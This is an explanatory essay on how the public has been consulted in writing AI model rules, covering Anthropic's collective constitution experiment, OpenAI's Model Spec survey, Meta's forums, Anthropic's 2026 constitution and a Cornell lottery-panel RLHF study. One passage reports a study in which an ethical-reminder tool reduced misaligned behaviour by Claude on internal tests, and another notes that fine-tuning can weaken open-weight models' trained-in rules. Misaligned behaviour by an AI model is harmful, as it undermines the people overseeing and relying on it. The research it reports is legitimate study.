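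| Measure | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

For the last two rows, people chatted with two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. The scores work like chess ratings. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's rules about 53 times in 100. Anthropic's first account of the work, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but Huang and colleagues later called the gap only just statistically significant. They also labelled the score "harmfulness" in one place, though their discussion treats a higher number as better.

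The clearest gain was in a bias test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine subjects, including age, race and disability. Anthropic described the difference as clear but small.

Some individual answers differed more. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the model with the public's rules explained at length why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. But the first model was also more likely to decline to give a political opinion. Both behaviors fit the public's request for objectivity. The researchers had looked for prompts that the two models would answer differently, so these examples show what the rules could change but not how often they did.

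Nobody directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also admitted that it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's rules may not have applied to any of them. A rule about disability, for example, has little effect in training if few of the prompts raise the subject.

### One rule reaches Claude

Anthropic built the model with the public's rules as a research experiment. Claude 3, launched in March 2024, still used mostly the principles Anthropic had published in May 2023. Anthropic added one principle from the consultation, which told Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) credits this principle with reducing Claude 3's stereotype bias.

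So members of the public did get a rule into a widely used commercial model, but Anthropic adopted only one, although about half of their ideas were new to it. The rule was easy to accept because few people would object to it and the experiment had linked the public's emphasis on accessibility to lower bias. Anthropic did not add the public's rules on balance and objectivity, which were the biggest difference between the two documents. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) cite the single rule as an example of the limits of consultation, in which people give their views but have no power over the finished model.

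### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and one winning team used a chatbot to interview people about the values behind their opinions. OpenAI said the results would not be binding. In a separate trial that June, the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans which AI risks worried them most, and hoped the ranking would inform OpenAI's tests and release criteria, according to the OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*.

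OpenAI later asked people about its own rules. By February 2025, it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a more systematic survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

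OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts on subjects people disagree about, with four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and give reasons. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

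The 80% figure may overstate how closely people agree with the Model Spec, because it compares their rankings with one model's rankings based on the document. Developers had already trained that model on human preferences, so it might have ranked answers much as people do even where the document was vague. OpenAI acknowledged this problem, and also that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback.

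OpenAI's staff and a reasoning model then looked for changes that would bring the document closer to participants' views. A researcher noticed, for example, that people would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives these results from the internal review of the proposals.

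| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content written for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted, as a clarification |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until after more research and product work |

The change that OpenAI accepted made explicit something its principles already allowed. Where participants wanted it to loosen a principle, it refused or deferred the change. It had a good reason to refuse tailored political content, though. A person judging a single conversation may see no harm in a message written for one undecided voter, but a company has to consider what happens when someone requests a million of them. OpenAI had no way to ask participants about this in the survey, and it did not consult them on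 its final wording.

Participants had less chance to set the agenda than the Americans who had used Polis. In data that OpenAI described in a follow-up, participants rated six criteria the company had supplied for a good answer, and could add their own. But they never saw each other's additions, so one person's unexpected idea could not win support from the rest.

### Does the Model Spec govern gpt-oss?

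OpenAI post-trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow the Model Spec, so public input to that document could in principle affect a model that anyone can download. The 2025 survey came too late to affect gpt-oss, because OpenAI published it on 27 August, after releasing the weights on 5 August.

OpenAI is also less able to enforce the Model Spec once the weights are public. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's instructions rank above the user's, and OpenAI can add filters and monitoring around the model. Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer writes all the instructions except those OpenAI trained into the model, and can weaken those with more training. A consultation on the Model Spec can therefore influence how gpt-oss behaves by default, but not how every copy behaves.

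### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta's consultation is the most relevant to open-weight models, because Meta was publishing the weights of Llama at the time. In October 2023 it held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, involving about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In Stanford's method, deliberative polling, participants give their opinions, receive background material, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and then give their opinions again. The final answers are meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter. Neither Polis nor OpenAI's survey attempted this to the same degree.

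Most participants thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it. Most also accepted chatbots that seem human, on the same condition. These answers suited Meta, which later let its assistant remember personal details. They were more about how to design a chatbot than about what a model should refuse. On refusals, Meta credited developers' complaints about Llama 2, which reached it without a forum.

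### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles, which had gained the disability rule, with a new constitution that explains at length how it wants Claude to behave and why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, so any other training should be consistent with it. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

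Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback while writing the document, and expects to consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. Its announcement mentions no public vote or survey, though the company had run an experiment with 1,000 Americans a little over two years earlier. Experts may well give better advice on a document this long, but the company chose them and they don't represent the public.

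The document's style also makes public comment harder. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to learn from, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany criticised Anthropic for assuming that people would not want to know the details. He argued that if the company thought the text inaccessible, it should have produced a version better suited to the public.

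Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, but that wording doesn't commit it to any change. One conversation led to an experiment. Scholars of character formation had described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause to call the tool.

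### Arguments over the method

Surveys reach people whom the software projects left out, because participants need only some spare time, not an employer who will pay for months of engineering. Recruiting a balanced sample also prevents the most active users from speaking for everyone else. The method is cheap by the standards of AI development. Anthropic gathered rules for a model from about as many people as an ordinary opinion poll surveys, and the resulting model lost no measurable ability.

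Huang and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people will never agree on one true morality to build into AI, so developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair. In his view, a fair procedure can help to produce such principles even when the participants disagree. In a Polis survey, everyone can propose a statement and every vote counts.

The trouble with this argument is that participants are treated equally only during the voting. In the exercises described here, the company or its partners chose the questions, who could take part and how to turn the answers into rules. The company then decided which rules to use. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its data and listing its judgement calls, which let outsiders check what it did. But participants had nobody to appeal to if their proposal was dropped.

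Peter and Devlin also object to the goal of a single set of rules. They think developers should design rules for a particular use and community, and allow conflicting values to coexist. They say a chatbot that advises voters needs very different standards from a character in a video game. Open-weight models make this easier, in their view, because people can adapt them to their own purposes. This avoids forcing one public's values on everybody, but doesn't settle who should decide the limits that every version ought to respect.

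The training would be hard to do without the company. Anthropic's researchers doubted that they could have trained their two models without close help from the people who invented Constitutional AI.

### Training on a panel chosen by lot

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), at Cornell University, tried a simpler approach with open weights in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Some governments choose citizens' assemblies by lottery, with quotas so that the members resemble the population. The researchers applied the same idea to the people whose ratings train a model.

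The panel came from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries rated chatbots' answers and gave details about themselves. A program chose 145 of 1,394 raters by lottery, using quotas to roughly match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The lottery raised the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allowed, so that people from scarce groups were not excluded.

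The researchers then trained versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on different sets of ratings. To compare the models, they used the 75-rule constitution that Anthropic's participants had written. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each rule and ranked the models' answers five times. The ranking was the same at all three sizes.

| Whose ratings trained the model | Raters | Comparisons between answers | Rank |
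|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 1 |
| PRISM's own sample of Americans | 230 | 9,541 | 2 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4 |
| Nobody (no post-training) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With 8 billion weights, the panel's model beat the model trained on everyone's unweighted ratings 61.8% of the time, and the weighted version beat that same model 52% of the time. The panel's advantage grew with model size, and it held when the researchers shortened the panel's training to rule out that its model had won simply by changing more.

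These results are encouraging for a method this cheap, but they don't show that representation caused most of the gain. Suppose that π is a rater's chance of selection and L is the model's average error on that rater's choices. Sana and colleagues prove that training on one random panel aims, on average, to reduce the same quantity as training on everyone with weights:

(1/145) × the sum of π × L over all raters

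The weighted version did much worse than the panel, which suggests that a balanced mix of people was not the main reason for the improvement. The main experiment used only one panel, so these 145 people may have given unusually useful ratings, or the models may have learned better from a small set of ratings. Comparing ten panels would help to settle this.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 panelists took part in PRISM from the United States, and 27 were in the UK. The panelists never met or discussed anything, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly or Meta's forum. An AI model, not the public, judged which answers best fit the public's rules.

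### The five kinds of influence

No company adopts survey answers directly, the way Google merges a patch into its code. The disability rule in Claude 3 is the best example of a company adopting something that outsiders began. There is no clear case of a company reversing its position, since OpenAI's change on political content only clarified the position it already held.

Participants voted in Anthropic's experiment, but their votes did not bind any company. In one respect they had less power than the outside members of MySQL's Steering Committee, who remain on the committee and can complain if Oracle ignores them. Survey participants finish after one session and may never learn how their answers were used.

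The consultations produced material that forks can use. Anthropic's public constitution, the answers to OpenAI's survey and the PRISM ratings are available to download, and the Cornell team did not need permission to combine two of them with Llama. But the team's models were for research, with no regular releases and no users to maintain them for, and Meta has no obligation to adopt its findings.
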